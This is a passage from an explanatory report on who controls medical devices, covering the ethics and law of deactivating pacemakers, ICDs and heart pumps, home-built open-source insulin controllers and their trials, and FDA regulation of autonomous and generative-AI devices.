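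A smaller study had similar results. According to Merner and colleagues, Klein and colleagues spoke in 2016 to people with conventional stimulators for depression or OCD, eight in focus groups and seven in individual interviews. Most would not have been comfortable having sole or main control over the stimulation and preferred to leave the settings to their clinicians.

Having more control over a device therefore doesn't reliably make people feel more in control. The advisory implant left every decision to its users and made some of them feel worse. Patients with continuous stimulators could decide almost nothing about their settings and felt better. It would still be a mistake for designers to give patients fewer controls because of these results, since feeling in control is a poor substitute for authority over the device when something goes wrong. A manic patient may feel entirely in control,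 and a contented patient may still need a way to stop the current at 2 a.m.

Nobody seems to have repeated Merner and colleagues' study with adaptive stimulators. A repeat would show whether people trust a controller as they trust a clinical team. Researchers would have to ask people more than once, because experience changes what they mean by control. Several participants in the original study said before surgery that an on–off switch would give them no control, but by the end they said the same switch gave them the main control over the device.

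## Who may switch off a device that keeps someone alive?

Deactivation means switching off a device, or one of its functions, while it stays in the body. Most people with a brain stimulator can turn it off, see how they feel and turn it back on, but deactivating a heart device may be the last treatment decision a person makes. The question usually comes up when someone is dying of heart failure or cancer, though a person who isn't dying can also ask for deactivation.

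### Shocks, pacing and heart pumps

"Turning off the device" can mean at least three things, with very different effects.

| What someone turns off | What happens to the body | How fast | Who can physically do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD shocks | Nothing, unless a dangerous rhythm starts and goes untreated | Death may come days or years later, often from another cause | A clinician with a programmer; anyone holding a magnet over most models, for as long as it stays there |
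| Pacing in someone who depends on it | The heart stops or beats very slowly, unless a natural rhythm takes over | Often seconds to minutes, but hard to predict | A clinician with a programmer |
| Heart pump | Blood flow falls, and the person becomes breathless and weak | Usually minutes to hours | The clinical team; the wearer or a carer can also interrupt it |

A clinician can turn off an ICD's shocks and leave its pacing on, including the rapid bursts that sometimes end a dangerous rhythm without pain.

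Sources disagree about what happens when pacing stops. *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, 2010) states that a patient who depends completely on pacing dies immediately. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* (Portig, Hofacker and colleagues, 2024) states that the heart normally starts a slow rhythm of its own. If the rhythm takes too long to start, the patient may die, pass out or survive with brain damage.

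The definition of dependence may explain some of the disagreement. One common test lowers the pacing rate to 30 beats a minute and counts the patient as dependent if no natural rhythm of at least that rate appears within 10 seconds. A patient counted as dependent might have a natural heartbeat after 15 seconds. Doctors therefore can't promise a quick death, and they need drugs for breathlessness and distress ready beforehand. About 16% of pacemaker patients were dependent in a study that Portig and colleagues cite.

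Stopping a heart pump often leads to rapid decline, with severe breathlessness and weakness, according to *When Technology Meets Its Limits* (2026). Mueller and colleagues (*Mayo Clinic Proceedings*, 2010) described 14 patients whose doctors withdrew this kind of support. All of them died within a day. Most modern pumps have no valve, so when one stops, blood can flow backwards through it into the heart, which may leave the patient worse off than with the failing heart alone.

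Lampert and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that employees of device manufacturers, rather than doctors or nurses, carry out about half of deactivations. They recommend that medical staff do it, with the company's employee giving technical help under supervision. Companies have their own policies on deactivation, and their employees may refuse to take part. If a patient is dying at home and the only available programming device belongs to the company, its policy can delay a decision that the patient and doctor have already made.

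A person with a heart pump can physically interrupt it, but doing so doesn't show a settled wish to die. *Inpatient Specialist Palliative Care in Patients With Left Ventricular Assist Devices (LVAD)* describes a 72-year-old man who interrupted his pump, perhaps by accident, and survived. After treatment for his symptoms and two weeks of discussions with his wife and the clinical team, he did not want the pump switched off.

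### What the professional statements say

In their statement for the Heart Rhythm Society, a US professional body, Lampert and colleagues hold that a patient with capacity may refuse any treatment or have it stopped, whether or not the patient is terminally ill and even if death will follow. They see no ethical or legal difference between declining a pacemaker and having it switched off ten years later. A clinician who continues a treatment that the patient has refused commits battery, whatever the motive.

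This right doesn't entitle a patient to have a surgeon remove the implant, because reprogramming has the same effect without the dangers of an operation. Nor can a patient force a particular clinician to do the reprogramming. A clinician who objects should say so without causing distress, continue to care for the patient and involve a willing colleague. If the clinician can't find one, the hospital's management or ethics committee should help.

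A clinician who believes that stopping a pacemaker is killing will probably also object to the duty to find a colleague who will do it. But patients can't reprogram their own pacemakers, so without that duty, one doctor's objection could keep a patient on a treatment they had refused.

The US position has not changed since the Heart Rhythm Society's 2010 statement, which the society reaffirmed in March 2023 and plans to assess again in 2028.

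European guidance covers ICDs clearly but pacemakers only briefly. The *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, issued by the European Heart Rhythm Association in 2010, concentrates on ICDs in patients with irreversible or terminal illness. Portig and colleagues found that the 2021 European pacing guidelines contain only one relevant sentence, which states that competent patients may refuse pacemaker treatment.

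In December 2025, five heart rhythm societies, including the US and European ones, published joint advice on changing a patient's device for a more or less complex one. In *Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades*, Keene, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) advise clinicians to reconsider the device whenever its battery runs down and to explain every option, including refusal. If a patient declines a new battery, the treatment ends without anyone having to switch the device off.

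### Is it refusal of treatment or killing?

Lampert and colleagues argue that deactivation isn't killing because the clinician intends to end an unwanted treatment, not the patient's life, and because the patient then dies of the underlying disease. The US Supreme Court relied on the same points in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997) to distinguish refusing treatment from assisted suicide.

Both reasons apply well to ICD shocks. Shocks hurt, so turning them off benefits a dying patient even if they live for another month. The doctor can sincerely hope that no dangerous rhythm occurs in that time.

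The point about intention is weaker for pacing, which patients usually can't feel. Lampert and colleagues accept that its direct burdens are minimal and point to indirect ones, such as prolonged dying and a loss of dignity. But stopping the pacemaker relieves those burdens only by bringing death sooner, so the death is hard to describe as an unintended side effect.

The point about cause is also incomplete. If a stranger secretly switched off the same pacemaker, most people would say the stranger had killed the patient. The disease and the physical act would be the same as in the doctor's case, so the disease can't explain why the doctor is innocent. The difference is that the patient has refused the treatment, so the doctor has no right to continue it.

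The patient's refusal therefore supports the consensus better than the doctor's intention or the cause of death does. It also fits the reasoning of the court, which based the right to refuse treatment on bodily integrity and freedom from unwanted touching, not on any right to hasten death.

Switching off a pacemaker only stops the pulses that the patient has refused, whereas a lethal injection does something new to the body, which a right to refuse treatment can't require anyone to do. This distinction answers a possible objection that a patient's wishes don't settle whether an act is killing, since a lethal injection is killing even when the patient asks for it.

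If a pacemaker ran for one day at a time and needed the patient's approval to continue, withholding approval would plainly be refusing treatment. Real pacemakers run for years without approval because that is safer and far more convenient. Somebody therefore has to act to switch one off, which may make it feel like killing, but it would be strange if this design choice took away a right patients would otherwise have.

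### Has the implant become part of the patient?

The main challenge to this view is that an implant differs from a machine beside the bed. After ten years in someone's chest, a pacemaker may seem as much a part of them as the heart it regulates, and doctors don't stop a patient's organs on request. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* calls this the "biofixtures" argument and suggests it helps explain why clinicians find deactivating an implant harder than taking someone off a ventilator.

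The physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy distinguishes treatments that have become part of the patient from those that have not. As *Is Left Ventricular Assist Device Deactivation Ethically Acceptable?* explains, he regards a "replacement" therapy as part of the patient's restored physiology. The more fully a treatment replaces what the body has lost, the closer withdrawing it comes to killing. A substitutive therapy performs the lost function without becoming part of the body in this way, so doctors may withdraw it like any other treatment.

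Unlike dialysis, which is a substitute, a transplanted kidney is a replacement because it works as the original did, responds to changes in the body, and needs no outside power or expert control. Lampert and colleagues apply these tests to pacemakers and ICDs and conclude that they lack the features of a replacement, though they note that others dispute this. A pacemaker, for example, needs a battery and has to be programmed by a specialist.

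They compare a pacemaker with a pig heart valve, which passes all the tests. Most people would be far more troubled by a request to remove the valve than by one to turn off the pacemaker. But removing the valve would injure the patient, because a surgeon would have to open the chest, while reprogramming a pacemaker injures nobody. That difference may explain the reaction without any theory about which objects belong to the body.

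A heart pump is harder to classify. At first it helps the heart, but the heart may come to depend on it entirely. *Is Left Ventricular Assist Device Deactivation Ethically Acceptable?* puts the pump in a grey zone between replacement and substitute, and notes that Sulmasy himself saw no absolute standard for sorting treatments. It recommends asking instead whether the pump's benefits still justify its burdens, given what the patient wants. Blood flows backward through a stopped pump, so the patient may die partly from a problem that the implant created. That is a reason to plan the withdrawal carefully, but it doesn't give anyone the right to keep the pump running against the patient's wishes.

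Sulmasy's distinction is also awkward for automated devices, because each improvement in their controllers makes them more like replacements. Some pacemakers already raise the heart rate when a sensor detects movement, and researchers are working on heart pumps that respond to the body's needs. If withdrawing a replacement is killing, patients would lose authority over their implants as the controllers improved, even though nothing else about their situation had changed.

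Even if a pacemaker becomes part of the body, this doesn't obviously help the opponents of deactivation, because people normally have more say over their own bodies than over hospital equipment. A right over one's body doesn't oblige anyone to help, and doctors may refuse, for example, to remove a healthy leg. But that is an argument about the doctor's conscience, which the consensus already protects.

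### How clinicians see the three devices

Clinicians broadly accept turning off an ICD's shocks in a dying patient but are more divided about pacing. Lampert and colleagues cite a survey in which about 10% of clinicians regarded stopping a pacemaker in a patient who depends on it as assisted suicide or euthanasia.

Portig and colleagues asked German hospital cardiologists what they would do if a patient asked them to stop pacing, and received 247 completed questionnaires. In principle, 84% thought it possible and right to grant such a request. The questionnaire then described three patients who depended completely on their pacemakers. Each understood the consequences of stopping, had written an advance directive and had the support of family and friends.

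| Patient | Cardiologists who would switch off the pacemaker |
|---|---|
| Aged 85, expected to die within hours or a few days | 61% |
| Aged 60, with metastatic pancreatic cancer and about three months to live | 28% |
| Aged 75, with no other serious illness, who had written that he wanted no life-sustaining devices from that age | 14% |

Under the US consensus, all three patients have the same right. The German cardiologists evidently gave a lot of weight to how soon the patient would die anyway. In every case, those who refused most often said they would feel responsible for an immediate death. About half feared causing unpleasant symptoms, and a similar share feared legal trouble. A few had seen patients suffer after a comparable deactivation.

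Fewer than half of the cardiology departments replied, and some returned several questionnaires, so the percentages may not represent German cardiologists in general. But the fall from 61% to 14% is too large to dismiss.

Portig and colleagues find the reluctance in the third case understandable, because the description doesn't say whether the man wants to be rid of a useless treatment or wants to die. Because the effects of stopping a pacemaker are hard to predict, they suggest telling him about assisted suicide, which is legal in Germany, if he wants to die. That may be good practical advice, but it also means that a man who asks only to stop a treatment could find it easier to get help with suicide than to have the treatment stopped.

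Switching off heart pumps also seems to trouble clinicians. *Depression and Suicidality in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Devices*, a review, reports a 2025 study in which Fried and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of patients. The clinicians found stopping a pump more ethically complex than stopping dialysis, and were less likely to agree to it. In the *Journal of Cardiac Failure* in 2017, McIlvennan and colleagues reported that heart specialists tended to see switching off the pump as the cause of death, while palliative care specialists tended to attribute death to the underlying disease. The two groups may look after the same patient, so they need to discuss this before the pump is switched off.

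Families can be just as divided. *The Dynamic Nature of Caregiving in Advanced Heart Failure*, a review of research on carers, found that many felt unprepared for the end of life with a heart pump, and that a few saw switching it off as suicide or murder.

### Where the law differs

US courts have treated life-sustaining devices alike, upholding the right to refuse both a ventilator and a feeding tube. None of the leading cases involved a pacemaker, but Lampert and colleagues argue that the same reasoning clearly covers heart implants.

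In Europe, the rules vary by country. Lampert and colleagues wrote in 2010 that some unnamed European countries prohibited stopping pacing in a dependent patient. Portig and colleagues say the question remains unsettled in Germany, which makes the cardiologists' fear of prosecution easier to understand. A patient who moves between countries can therefore lose or gain the right to have the same pacemaker switched off.

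The law also differs on who decides for a patient who has lost capacity. If the patient hasn't appointed anyone, most US states give the decision to a relative, following a list set by law that usually starts with the spouse. States can still require strong proof of the patient's wishes. In *Cruzan* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of what the patient would have wanted before her parents could stop her tube feeding.

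In England and Wales, a spouse has no automatic power to decide. Unless the patient appointed someone with that authority, the clinical team must act in the patient's best interests after consulting the people close to them. A written refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors only if the patient signed it before a witness and stated that it applies even if life is at risk. A note reading only "No machines" would be useful evidence of what the patient wanted, but it wouldn't bind doctors.

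### Shocks in the last days of life

For most dying patients with an ICD, the practical question is whether anyone will turn off the shocks in time. Lampert and colleagues estimate that 20% of ICD patients receive shocks in their last weeks. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* cites estimates for the last 24 hours that include 12% of 83 patients in a US trial whose ICDs were still active, and 24% in a Swedish study. Among the Japanese patients, 27% had a shock in their last month. These patients had very advanced heart failure, which makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely, so the figure is probably too high for someone dying of cancer.

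The most detailed recent figures on deactivation come from Leiden in the Netherlands, where al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 1,606 ICD patients who died between 2006 and 2022 (*Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*). Clinicians had turned off the shocks before death for 42% of these patients. The yearly figure rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but nearly all of the increase came before 2015.

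The 42% somewhat understates how well the hospital did, because nobody can plan for a sudden death. Without sudden deaths and those of unknown cause, the share is about half. Timing is a bigger concern, because a third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life, when a patient may already have had several shocks or be too ill to take part in the decision.

Clinicians had turned off the shocks in 59% of patients who died of cancer but 45% of those who died of heart failure. Heart failure tends to get worse, improve after a stay in hospital and then get worse again, so neither the patient nor the doctor knows which crisis will be the last. Al Jaff and colleagues suggest raising the subject after the first hospital admission for heart failure, because about one in six patients dies within 30 days of being admitted.

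Many patients don't know that they have a choice. In a European study that al Jaff and colleagues cite, only 25% of patients knew, when they received their ICD, that doctors could turn off its shocks near the end of life. In Northern Ireland, researchers found a record of a discussion for at most 52% of patients, and clinicians had deactivated the ICD in 36%.

### When the patient can no longer decide

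Lampert and colleagues say clinicians should want stronger proof of a patient's decision-making capacity when the consequences are more serious. Clinicians should therefore assess capacity more carefully before stopping pacing than before turning off shocks. A patient's disagreement with the doctor isn't evidence of incapacity.

If a patient's loss of capacity may be temporary, Keene and colleagues advise waiting where possible. A magnet can suspend an ICD's shocks while the patient recovers or staff find out who may decide. Stopping pacing does not leave time for this if the patient has no heartbeat without it.

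When a patient won't regain the capacity to decide, clinicians look for an advance directive or a surrogate, a person with legal authority to decide for the patient. The surrogate should follow the patient's wishes if they are known, and otherwise consider the patient's best interests. Lampert and colleagues suggest asking what the patient would say if they could wake for 15 minutes, understand their condition fully and then return to it. The question may help a daughter who would never choose to switch off her father's device but knows that he would have asked her to.

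Few advance directives mention the patient's device, so they often leave the question unanswered. Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff don't try to restart the heart, but an implanted defibrillator (ICD) will still give shocks. Staff also shouldn't assume that a patient with such an order wants the ICD switched off, because some people refuse chest compressions and a breathing tube but choose to keep their ICD active.

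Wishes can also change after someone signs a directive. *End-of-life decision-making and changing preferences* reports that a growing number of Japanese patients with heart pumps don't want to continue using them as they approach the end of life. An old directive may therefore be out of date, whether it asks for every treatment or refuses them all.

An ICD or pacemaker keeps running unless someone acts. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* points out that this can go on for years without anyone having a reason to ask whether the device still helps, while the patient's health and priorities change. Dialysis needs several sessions a week, and each one is a reason to ask. Even when an implanted device needs a new battery, the question may not come up. In Leiden, 11% of patients had an operation to replace their device in the last year of life. Some of them probably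 had good reasons to expect to live longer, but others may have had surgery for a device they would soon want turned off.

It makes sense to continue pacing by default, because a mistaken deactivation could kill someone who wanted to live, whereas a pacemaker left on rarely causes discomfort. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* adds that pacing usually doesn't prolong dying either, because a failing heart eventually stops responding to the pulses. *Comprehensive care for people living with heart failure* states that, from a medical point of view, nobody should ever question keeping pacing functions on. That is too strong, since a patient may have non-medical reasons for wanting them off, but it is sound advice when nobody knows what the patient wanted.

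The same default works badly for shocks, which can cause a dying person pain for no benefit. A better rule would require someone to raise the question of switching them off at a fixed point, such as a terminal diagnosis or admission to a hospice, and record the answer. Switching them off automatically after a terminal diagnosis would go too far, because some patients want every extra week. Lampert and colleagues also suggest considering a magnet, with instructions, for terminally ill patients to keep at home. If the shocks start at night and the patient has already decided against them, a relative can use the magnet to stop them while a clinician with a programmer is on the way.

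## May people build or alter their own controller?

A relative who holds a magnet over an ICD can stop its shocks but can't change the rules that trigger them. Thousands of people with type 1 diabetes can change how their insulin controllers work, because they run open-source ones that other patients and parents wrote. These controllers are conventional control software, and anyone may read, copy and change the code. In *Open-source automated insulin delivery*, an international consensus statement for clinicians, Braune, Lal and colleagues (2021) estimated that more than 10,000 people were using such systems.

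### Why people built their own

By 2013 people could buy a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but hardly any product let the sensor's readings control the pump. According to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, patients and parents began writing software to connect the two, under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting. They relied on the weak wireless security of some older Medtronic pumps, which also let strangers interfere with the pumps. Someone had demonstrated this weakness at a security conference in 2011.

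Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote one of the first algorithms and published the code in 2015, according to The Hospitalist (2022). Their project is called OpenAPS. Two phone apps, Loop for iPhones and AndroidAPS, appeared the same year. All three were in use before the FDA approved the first commercial system in 2016.

That first commercial system, the MiniMed 670G, aimed for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL and offered no lower target. The builders wanted to choose their own target and adjust the limits for exercise, illness or pregnancy. Parents wanted to watch and control a child's pump from another room or from work, and many users wanted live access to their own data. In a survey that Braune and colleagues describe, nearly all respondents also hoped for better glucose levels, less daily work and better sleep.

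Commercial systems now meet some of these wishes. The twiist offers lower glucose targets, and most systems let a parent see a child's readings. The case for building a controller is therefore weaker than it was in 2015, at least where people can get and afford the newer systems.

### Who decides in a home-built system

Users of Loop or AndroidAPS normally build the app from published code on a computer, then install it on their own phone. They therefore make several decisions that a manufacturer would otherwise make.

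| Task | Usual commercial system | Open-source system |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying and updating the software | The company | Volunteers write it; the user builds and installs each version |
| Limiting automatic insulin | Mostly the company, sometimes the clinician | The user |
| Choosing how long the software assumes insulin acts | The company, or the clinician within a few options | The user, from presets or a custom curve |
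| Helping when something fails | A company helpline | Online guides and other users |
| Reporting injuries to the regulator | The company must | The user or clinician can |

The volunteers who develop AndroidAPS keep a little authority over how people use it. The app makes new users complete a series of learning objectives over several weeks before it unlocks its advanced features, though someone who can edit the code could remove this step.

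#### One dose, step by step

AndroidAPS runs the OpenAPS algorithm. In this invented example, the user has set a target of 110 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50 and a basal rate of 1 unit an hour. The user has also capped active insulin at 3 units, and 2.9 units are already active.

1. The app reads the sensor and makes several forecasts from different assumptions, for instance about how a meal will absorb. Suppose they come out at 190, 150 and 120 mg/dL.
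2. It doses for the lowest forecast: (120 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0.2 units. The highest would have called for 1.6. The forecasts already include the active insulin, so the app doesn't subtract it again.
3. It checks the ceiling, which leaves room for only 0.1 unit.
4. It tells the pump to deliver 1.2 units an hour for the next 30 minutes, which adds the 0.1 unit.
5. Five minutes later it repeats the calculation and replaces the command.

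If the lowest forecast is under the target, the app cuts basal insulin or stops it. If the phone loses power, the temporary rate runs out and the pump returns to 1 unit an hour, so a lost connection can't leave a high rate running all night. A newer feature, the "supermicrobolus", gives part of the insulin at once as a small bolus and reduces the basal rate to compensate, which makes the insulin act sooner.

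All of this depends on the settings the user enters. If the correction factor is wrong, every forecast is wrong too, and the ceiling protects users only if they set it sensibly.

### The CREATE trial

The best evidence is from CREATE, a randomized trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 44 people a modified version of AndroidAPS and 53 people a pump and sensor without automatic control. Participants were aged 7 to 70, and about half were children. Most had never used automated delivery, according to The Hospitalist, so they weren't the enthusiasts who usually build these systems.

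After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, and it was similar in children and adults. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. Two people left the AndroidAPS group because of connection problems.

This is good evidence that the algorithm works, but it is little evidence about rare harm. The AndroidAPS group contributed about 20 person-years. Even at 10 severe lows per 100 person-years, roughly the rate under standard care in the iLet trial, the group would have had only about two events on average, so seeing none could easily be luck. The participants also used software that researchers had prepared, with a pump that wasn't yet on sale, so CREATE didn't test systems that people assemble at home from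 an old pump and online instructions.

### What larger studies add

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 Americans aged 1 to 71 who had just started Loop on their own or with the community's help. Over six months their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and their average HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.5%.

Reported severe lows fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years. The software probably didn't cause the whole drop. Participants supplied the first figure from memory, while the researchers checked each later event against a definition. Some people may also have tried Loop after an unusually high number of lows.

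The participants were unusual. Among those who gave the information, 70% had a household income of at least $100,000, and 86% had a university degree or a parent with one. Their average HbA1c was already under 7%, a common treatment goal. Of the 799 people who enrolled, the researchers excluded 241, nearly all because they supplied too little data. Some of them may have stopped using Loop because they disliked it, in which case the results leave out the people for whom it worked worst.

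Comparisons with commercial systems have the same problem. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* summarizes a British study of 68 people in which HbA1c fell by 0.9 points with open-source systems and 0.1 with the MiniMed 670G. People who build a controller are likely to watch it closely, whereas many 670G users turned theirs off. A randomized comparison with a current commercial system would be far more useful.

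### Running without meal announcements

Some users have stopped telling their controllers about food. Lal, Braune and colleagues state in their January 2026 review, *Fully closed-loop systems*, that OpenAPS-based systems were then the only way to do this outside trials, since no regulator had cleared a commercial system for it. The controller detects an unexpected rise in glucose and responds with a quick series of small boluses, without using machine learning. Users can also announce one meal and not the next, because the software, unlike the iLet, doesn't learn its doses from past announcements.

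In Pancreas4ALL, one of two trials the review describes, 16 adolescents at a camp spent three days each with exact carbohydrate entries, rough meal announcements and no announcements. Average time in range was about 80% to 83% in every mode, but three supervised days at a camp are not a demanding test.

In CLOSE-IT, a longer trial, adults used AndroidAPS with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and then half of them, chosen at random, stopped announcing meals for another 12. In preliminary results, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, though the data were compatible with a loss of up to an hour and a half. Many people would accept that loss to avoid announcing meals several times a day, but someone planning a pregnancy might not.

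Users still have to tell these systems about exercise, and the systems work best with smaller, lower-carbohydrate meals. Lal and colleagues warn that users may forget to announce exercise once they stop announcing food, or may exercise less to avoid having to announce it. The review, which Lewis co-wrote, is more enthusiastic than two small trials justify, although it calls for larger ones. It also reports that many users have no technical background. This fairly answers the claim that only programmers can manage these systems, but it doesn't show how well the average patient would do.

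### What should a clinician do?

A doctor may first hear about a home-built controller when a patient arrives already using one. The consensus statement by Braune and colleagues, which 44 health professionals and four legal experts from more than 20 countries helped to shape, says the doctor should support the patient's informed choice. In practice this means:

- explaining that no regulator has approved the system, and discussing approved alternatives;
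- checking that the patient understands insulin dosing and can already manage a pump and sensor;
- reviewing the glucose data and helping with settings, or referring the patient to someone who can;
- continuing to prescribe pumps and sensors even if the patient means to use them this way;
- recording the discussion and reporting any injury.

The statement advises new users to set up the system to prevent low blood sugar before they try for tighter control. It doesn't recommend open-source systems over commercial ones, and it tells clinicians not to break local law.

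Eight of its 12 main authors had personal experience of using open-source systems. They know more about these systems than most doctors do, but they may also be readier to trust them. In *Open source automated insulin delivery* (2019), Oliver, Reddy and colleagues were more cautious and stressed that the legal and risk frameworks were still undefined. Two of them worked for device companies, so both groups included people with a stake in the question.

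### The FDA's warning

On 17 May 2019 the FDA (2019) warned patients and clinicians against diabetes devices it had not authorized for sale. The warning also covered combinations of authorized parts that their makers never meant to work together, because nobody had evaluated the new risks. The FDA cited one serious case, in which a patient needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), an unauthorized device had taken the signal from an authorized sensor and converted it to glucose values with its own algorithm.

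JDRF, a type 1 diabetes charity, replied that the warning was no surprise and that a growing number of people had benefited from home-built systems. Only one overdose had been reported among thousands of users, but the official count could miss many problems, because a company has to report the injuries it hears about, while a home builder may only post about a problem in an online forum.

### From Loop to Tidepool Loop

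Tidepool, a non-profit founded in 2013 by the father of a child with type 1 diabetes, launched a project in 2018 to get an official version of Loop into the App Store. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023. Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) explain in *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance* that Tidepool had to show that its app was as safe and effective as Tandem's Control-IQ, which was already on the market. Tidepool's clinical evidence came from an observational study of Loop users.

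Clearance didn't immediately help anyone, because the app needed a compatible pump. Ten months later, Downey and colleagues could still find none on sale. A compatible pump, the twiist, eventually became available.

Authorization gave people a version of Loop that they didn't have to build, with a company to call when it failed, but it also gave them less control over it. People who build Loop themselves can choose a custom curve for how long insulin acts, while twiist users can't change the duration. Anyone may modify a copy of Tidepool's public code, but Tidepool needs new clearance before releasing a significant change to the controller. A volunteer project can release a change as soon as its own testers are satisfied, so both improvements and mistakes can reach users quickly.

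### Is there a right to alter one's own device?

People with type 1 diabetes already choose their own insulin doses several times a day, usually alone and without needing approval for each one, even though a wrong dose can kill them. It would be odd to let a competent adult inject 10 units on a guess but forbid her to run a program that checks three forecasts before adding a tenth of a unit. She also bears most of the risk if the program is wrong.

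One answer is that a bad injection happens once, while the person is awake, but a software error can repeat every five minutes through the night and reach everyone who installs the same version. That is a good reason to cap active insulin and test updates, but not to ban home-built controllers altogether, since commercial pumps carry a similar risk. Open code lets strangers look for mistakes, though most users can't read it and have to trust the volunteers who write it, much as other patients trust a company.

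The right to alter a device doesn't oblige its manufacturer to help, but Braune and colleagues ask manufacturers to let users send commands securely to modern pumps that are still under warranty. If manufacturers block all outside controllers on new pumps, determined builders will keep using old, sometimes second-hand pumps with known security flaws. A manufacturer may reasonably fear blame for doses it didn't calculate, but the pump could record which controller sent each command.

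The argument doesn't extend easily to every device. An insulin user can try a cautious change, watch the glucose readings for a few hours and undo it. Someone who changed the rules of their own implanted defibrillator might already be unconscious when the change was first tested, and unable to undo it.

#### Children

At least a fifth of users are 19 or younger, and Lum and colleagues' study included 67 children under seven. A parent who builds a controller for a toddler is risking somebody else's body, so the argument from self-determination doesn't apply. The parent has to show that the system is in the child's interest.

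It may often be acceptable for parents to use a self-built controller for their child. Parents already have to dose small children by hand, and many commercial systems weren't approved for the youngest when the consensus statement appeared. CREATE found similar benefits in children aged 7 to 15 and in older participants. Braune and colleagues ask parents to involve the child in the decision and seek the child's agreement. The people who look after the child should also be able to stop the controller and give insulin another way. A school nurse who has never seen the app and has no helpline to call needs to be able to do this more than she needs to understand the algorithm.

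#### People who copy settings

Someone who finds the settings confusing may copy a friend's. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, but she copies a correction factor of 25. If the lowest glucose the controller forecasts is 160 and her target is 110, it calculates 2 units instead of 1, enough to bring her down to 60. If she has also copied the friend's limit on active insulin, that limit may not stop the dose.

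There seem to be no figures on how often this happens. The friend doesn't have a clinic's duty to check the result, though defenders of open-source systems can point out that a clinic can also enter a wrong number and that AndroidAPS teaches its users what the settings mean. It would be sensible for the software to compare new settings with the person's recent insulin use and refuse to start automatic control if the two were far apart. Users could still remove the check, but they would have to do it deliberately.

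#### Clinicians who have to treat the results

Most users will keep an unapproved controller whether or not their doctor agrees with the choice, so refusing to discuss it only means that nobody with medical training looks at the settings. A doctor may object that the patient chose the system and the hospital now has to deal with the ketoacidosis, but doctors treat the results of many risky choices.

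The objection is stronger when a doctor is asked to adjust an algorithm she doesn't understand. She shouldn't have to pretend to be competent, and it is better for her to refer the user to someone else than to guess. In return, the user should be ready to manage without the controller. *Automated insulin delivery* (Sherr, Heinemann and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European and American diabetes associations, says that anyone using an automated system should be able to go back to ordinary pump treatment or injections if it fails. For someone who built their own, this means keeping the pump's basal rates up to date and carrying a note of them, so that an emergency doctor can turn the controller off without working out how it was built.

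## What do regulators require, and who answers for harm?

People who build their own insulin controller decide what it may do without asking a regulator. Most other users get a device that a regulator or an independent testing body has reviewed. Reviewers check whether the device is safe enough and works well enough for its intended use. They rarely decide whose judgement should prevail when the user and the controller disagree.

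The FDA cleared both the iLet and the twiist, although they give users different amounts of control. iLet users can't choose the size of a dose, while the twiist can't give a correction bolus until its user confirms it. The FDA required each company to show that its own arrangement was acceptably safe, but not that it gave the user the right amount of authority.

Regulators indirectly influence who has control. Under the FDA's 2023 guidance, a company that relies on users to catch a danger should prove that users can do so. This may lead the company to let the controller act instead. But the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, and its reviews don't decide who pays for an injury. Members of an FDA advisory panel on generative AI disagreed about whether the agency should address accountability, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

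### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. The paper ranks software by how independently it acts. That question applies to any controller, including those in closed-loop devices, which the paper isn't about because most of them run conventional control software.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices has no legal force. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled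 Medical Devices*. That could take years, because Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the key guidance came years after a similar FDA paper on AI in 2019.

The FDA's framework places software on an activity axis, based on what it does and how independently, and on a second axis based on how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis. The insulin examples below are invented.

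| Position | What it means | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pointing to an action | Estimates the risk of low glucose this week |
| Informational, action-directing | Tells someone what to do | Advises 24 units of basal insulin tonight |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Acts while a clinician oversees it | Adjusts a hospital insulin drip with a nurse in charge |
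| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts alone | Changes a pump's dose while the user sleeps |

#### Suggesting a dose and delivering it

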